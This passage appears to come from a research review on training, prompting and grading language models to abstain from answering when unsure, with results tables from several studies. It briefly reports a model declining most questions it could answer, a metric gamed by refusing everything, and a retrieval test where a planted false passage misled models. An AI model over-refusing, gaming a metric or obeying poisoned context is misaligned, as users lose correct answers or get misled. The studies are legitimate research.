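A system that sets its threshold using a small calibration set answers fewer questions. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, set a target error rate of 15% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, and scored the answers of two models by an entropy measure. With 100 calibration questions, their systems answered 31% of the questions and exceeded the target in 26% of random trials. With 1,500, they answered 48% and exceeded the target in 12% of trials. Thresholds chosen without a safety margin exceeded the target in 61% to 72% of trials across CoQA and a medical test, though only by one or two percentage points on average.

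The correctness labels also have to be accurate, since every guarantee concerns answers that the labeller calls wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 Temporal Sequences answers by hand and found that a word-overlap score had misjudged 45 of them. They switched to a judge model, which misjudged four.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail after launch, because users ask about new subjects and companies update models and rewrite prompts. Unfamiliar material can even look safer. Ren and colleagues' summariser had lower perplexity on CNN articles than on the BBC articles it was trained on. A threshold set on the BBC articles would then let through more bad summaries as the model did worse. An average guarantee also doesn't protect each group of users. A system that is wrong on 2% of history questions and 18% of medical ones meets a 10% limit if it gets equal numbers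 of both.

An operator can catch some of these failures by continuing to grade a random sample of answers after launch. The sample should include withheld answers, because otherwise nobody will notice when the system starts refusing questions it could have answered correctly.

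## Should models be trained and graded to abstain when confidence is low?

A threshold is applied outside the model and requires a score for every answer. A developer can instead train the model to say "I'm not sure", using normalised likelihood as the training signal. In the main test of this idea, errors fell sharply, but the most accurate model also lost more than two fifths of its right answers. The case for changing how tests are graded is stronger than the case for this training, because most tests give a model no reason to abstain.

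### Training on likelihood alone

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, took 700 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA for development and another 700 for testing, with no subject appearing in both. Six open models answered the training questions, and the researchers calculated the average log-probability of each answer. They then fine-tuned each model to say "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest averages and to repeat its original answer to the others, whether or not that answer was right.

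A second version of each model was trained on correctness labels instead, with "I'm not sure" as the target wherever the original answer did not match the reference. Gemma 2 27B, a model from a different family, graded the test answers. In the table, the error rate is the share of a model's answers that were wrong among the questions it answered.

| Model | AUC of likelihood | Error rate before | Error rate, trained on labels | Error rate, trained on likelihood | Coverage, trained on likelihood |
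|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.82 | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.76 | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.78 | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.73 | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

The confidence intervals for the two kinds of training overlap on all six models. Asaria and colleagues conclude that they could not detect a difference, which they note is weaker than showing that the methods are equal. The comparison also favours likelihood, because the likelihood-trained models answered fewer questions and a model that answers fewer can keep to easier ones. Asaria and colleagues tried to match coverage, but the likelihood-trained models answered 8% to 38% of questions, compared with their estimate of roughly 15% to 50% for the labelled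 models.

The main drawback is that trained models answer fewer questions. If the original Llama 3.1 8B answered everything, it got about 55 of every 100 questions right and 45 wrong. After training, it got 32 right and 6 wrong, and declined the other 62. Losing those right answers to avoid the wrong ones is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. Qwen3 4B's right answers fell from 34 to 7 per 100 questions.

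It isn't clear that training improves on a plain threshold, and the paper doesn't compare the two. Assuming an AUC of 0.86 and the bell curves from the previous section, a threshold that let Llama 3.1 8B answer 38% of questions would leave an error rate of about 12%, lower than the 16.4% after training. Real scores are usually less regular than bell curves, so this difference may not be real. Training removes the need to compute a score once the model is in use, but an operator who wants the model to answer a different share of questions has to train it again.

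Asaria and colleagues name confidently wrong answers as the method's main failing. They report that 36% of all items were wrong answers with likelihoods too high for the signal to flag. That figure can't describe any row of the table, where the system answered at most about 7% of questions wrongly. It presumably comes from a looser threshold, at which the system answered far more questions. Training can make the problem slightly worse, because it uses confident wrong answers as targets and so reinforces them.

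In a control experiment, the researchers trained the models harder on the answers to their low-likelihood questions instead of teaching them to abstain. Hallucination stayed at its original level, so the gain from abstention training seems to come from declining questions rather than learning facts. The control used only 250 questions. The main experiment was also limited to one training run per model, short English questions, models of at most 8 billion parameters, and a single judge.

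### Training on labels

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and Lin, 2023) introduced the labelled method that Asaria and colleagues copied. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the method as finding the questions that a model gets wrong, then training the model to answer them with a refusal such as "I don't know". R-Tuning made models better both at answering questions they knew and at declining ones they didn't, and the refusal behaviour carried over to tasks outside the training data.

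Unlike likelihood, labels mark confident errors as errors, so a model trained on them could learn to decline the kinds of question on which it is confidently wrong. The six models in the table show no clear sign of doing so. Learning that it is wrong about one film's director may teach a model little about which other directors it has wrong, and a few hundred examples may be too few to reveal a broader pattern.

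Reinforcement learning can also train a model to abstain, using a reward that penalises wrong answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compared this approach with a separate selector that decides whether to release a finished answer. All the systems used Qwen3 14B. For a required confidence $\tau$, the reward was $1-\tau$ for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and zero for "IDK", so answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right is above $\tau$.

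The selector was a copy of the model, fine-tuned on 8,000 labelled candidate answers to estimate whether an answer to a given question was right. The simplest alternative filtered answers by the untrained model's own true-or-false judgement of its answer, which was converted into a probability using 500 labelled examples. The table averages results for required confidences of 65% and 85%, and includes only the highest-scoring of the four reinforcement-learning variants.

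| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA error rate | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open error rate | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the required confidence | 79.4% | 42.9% | -0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | -0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | -0.023 |
| Filter on the model's own judgement | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | -0.031 |
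| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | -0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector gave more answers than the filter and got fewer of them wrong, but it had trained on TriviaQA questions. On NQ-Open, which it had never seen, it still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.79. However, every system scored below zero, the score for refusing every question. The selector's probability estimates were too high on NQ-Open because Terven and colleagues had fitted the conversion from scores to probabilities on TriviaQA. Exact matching probably exaggerates the failure, since a partial human review found valid answers among those marked wrong, but correcting those marks did not raise the selector's score above zero.

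The reinforcement-learning results varied too much between runs to show whether any of the changes tried were beneficial. One possible reason is that the training method compares each sampled response with others to the same question. If all eight samples are answers, the penalty $\tau$ lowers every reward equally and cancels out of the comparison, so training doesn't push the model towards abstaining, however large the penalty. The runs were short and used a single machine, so they are weak evidence of what a large laboratory could achieve.

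In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that have no answer or whose answer is missing from the supplied text. They compared the logits of tokens that begin a refusal with those of tokens that begin an answer. Across ten models, this margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. Here too, a separate component beat the models' own decisions. A small network trained on selected internal activations made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often and reduced unnecessary refusals by a factor of 2.5. These figures may not carry over to trivia, where a model has to recognise gaps in its own knowledge rather than questions that nobody could answer.

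### Asking for abstention in the prompt

A developer who can't train the model can change its instructions. Telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain has effects that vary widely between models. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction on PopQA. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. GPT-5 mini declined to answer more than half of the questions it would have got right.

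I-CALM is a longer prompt with three parts: a request for a confidence figure, a scoring scheme (1 point for a right answer, -1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining), and a list of principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." Whenever the model abstained, the researchers then made it guess, to find out whether it would have answered correctly.

The comparison of I-CALM with normalised likelihood was possible only on Llama, because the other two models' interfaces did not supply the probabilities. With each method answering 45% of the questions, 60.5% of the answers selected by likelihood were wrong, compared with 57.1% for stated confidence and 51.5% for I-CALM. I-CALM answered about 22 questions in 100 correctly, and likelihood about 18. The error rates of both I-CALM and likelihood are far too high for most uses. With the plain prompt, 68% of answers were wrong, so Llama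 knew too few of the facts for any method to make its answers reliable.

The likelihood result, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.60 under the bell-curve assumption, is also much weaker than the 0.86 Asaria and colleagues found for a similar Llama model. The two experiments used different questions, prompts and marking, and PopQA alone contains more obscure subjects than a mixture of PopQA and TriviaQA.

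GPT-5 mini does not seem to maximise its expected score. With 0.4 points for abstaining, it should answer only when it is at least 70% sure, but 36% of the answers it gave were wrong. In a version without the list of principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 left the error rate at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered it to 29%, although with a reward that large the model should never have answered. Developers can therefore use announced payoffs to adjust a model's behaviour, but they have to measure the effect. For this model, a simple threshold on stated confidence had an error rate of 32%, slightly better than I-CALM at the same coverage.

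### Tests that reward guessing

Developers choose between models and training methods largely by their test scores. In the paper that contains the theorem on error rates, Kalai and colleagues argue that this keeps models hallucinating. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing has the higher expected score, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

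Kalai and colleagues propose stating a required confidence $t$ in each question's instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. This is the cost rule of the previous section, solved for the penalty (3 points for a 75% threshold, for example). School examinations have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty, and that established tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge should use it. A separate hallucination test would have little effect while the main tests still rewarded guesses.

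The later version in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, calls such tests "open rubric" and tries them out. Four leading models from late 2025 answered the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. As a simple safeguard, each model then answered again and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The reported scores imply these results when the question doesn't mention scoring:

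| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the safeguard removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. Most people would call that an improvement, but the model's score would drop from 49% to 42% on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. If each wrong answer instead loses one point, its average score per question rises from 0.05 to 0.28.

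When Kalai and colleagues also stated the scoring in the question, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty they tried, including zero. Abstaining makes no sense without a penalty, so for that case they changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers. The experiment therefore shows that a developer could gain from comparing two answers under any stated penalty, but not that one fixed procedure raises scores under all of them. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher.

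Stating the penalty for errors makes a test fair but less like ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify how sure a model should be. A model could learn to abstain only when the instructions mention a penalty, so it would be sensible to keep some tests that penalise errors without saying so.

### How often leading models guess now

At least one prominent test already penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy and has 3,000. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and refusals count as zero.

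The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Unlike selective risk, it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports the lowest rates for Gemini 4 Argon (4%), Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%). Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures imply that it answered 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 69%.

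Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. That score and its hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and left 37% unanswered. Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Carbon did. A user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would be better off with Carbon. Someone who can easily check answers might prefer Fable, which guesses more.

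Guessing rates have fallen quickly for some models. When the test appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 28%, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate on the earlier questions had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. These results show that models can learn to guess less, but the companies have not said whether token probabilities played any part, so the results are not evidence for using likelihood to teach them.

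The hallucination rate alone is easy to game, since a model that refuses every question scores zero. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines it with accuracy in an overall ranking of models, giving accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. For a model that gets 60% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 10%, one more guess raises the combined score only if its chance of being right is above 59%, which is close to the threshold that a penalty of 1 would set.

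### What abstaining costs, and what else a system could do

Abstention affects some users more than others. In Asaria and colleagues' data, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 89% of questions about the least popular quarter of subjects and 32% about the most popular. Their method handles rare subjects by refusing to answer, so someone asking about a village or a minor poet would be refused nearly every time, while someone asking about Paris would rarely be refused. Refusing may still be right when the model knows so little, but an average coverage of 38% does not show this difference. An operator should measure coverage separately for rare subjects and for any group of users likely to ask about them.

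With retrieval, a model can answer some of these questions instead of declining them. This works best when the search finds either good evidence or none. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to abstain if the supplied passages were insufficient. When the answer was missing from the passages, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. Setiawan then altered one passage so that it supported a wrong answer, for instance by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. The models then answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name.

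Comparing the answer with the model's answer without documents reduced the 41.6% to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers. A likelihood threshold would probably not help, since a misleading passage can also raise the model's confidence. Models that use retrieval therefore need to abstain sometimes, and Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

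A model can also give a less specific answer instead of abstaining. Asked for Kalai's birthday, a model with high confidence only in the season could answer "sometime in autumn", which is true and may be enough. Kalai and colleagues list hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking the user a question as alternatives to "I don't know". Normalised likelihood can't identify which detail to leave out, but a system could use it to decide when to add a warning such as "I'm not certain, but". If the system flagged a correct answer by mistake, the user would still see the answer, with an unnecessary warning.

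Handing doubtful questions to a person avoids losing the answers the model would have got right, but it takes up that person's time. In the Llama 3.1 8B example, 62 of every 100 questions would go to someone, and the model would have got 24 of those right. A medical service might accept that workload for a small number of serious questions, but a general search assistant could not. A handover looks more practical with a model that declines about a third of hard questions, as Gemini 4 Carbon does, and even more practical if the model's everyday questions are easier than the test's.

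### Can users do the filtering?

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives reason to doubt that people can recognise when to distrust an AI answer. If they can't, a system can't rely on them to filter its answers. The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers picked questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

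In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. A repeat with prepared AI answers gave 44% and 3%. Three further experiments offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one:

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Declined, no AI, money at stake | Declined, with AI, money at stake |
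|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| AI on request, with reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer always shown | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Financial incentives made people somewhat more careful. When AI was available, they asked for advice a little less often and got more answers right. But they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI, even when errors were penalised.

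The AI answers also displaced knowledge people already had. Without money at stake, participants who had no AI got 27.5% of the questions right, while those who had it got 9.2% right. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rating rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. So withholding a bad answer may both prevent an error and let some users find the right answer themselves, which adds to the value of abstaining in the cost rule.

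The experiments were a hard test of users because the AI's advice was almost always wrong and the questions were about things that mattered to no one. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. They also did not test answers that came with a warning or a confidence figure. Developers who plan to hedge doubtful answers instead of withholding them should therefore test with real users whether the hedge changes what people do.
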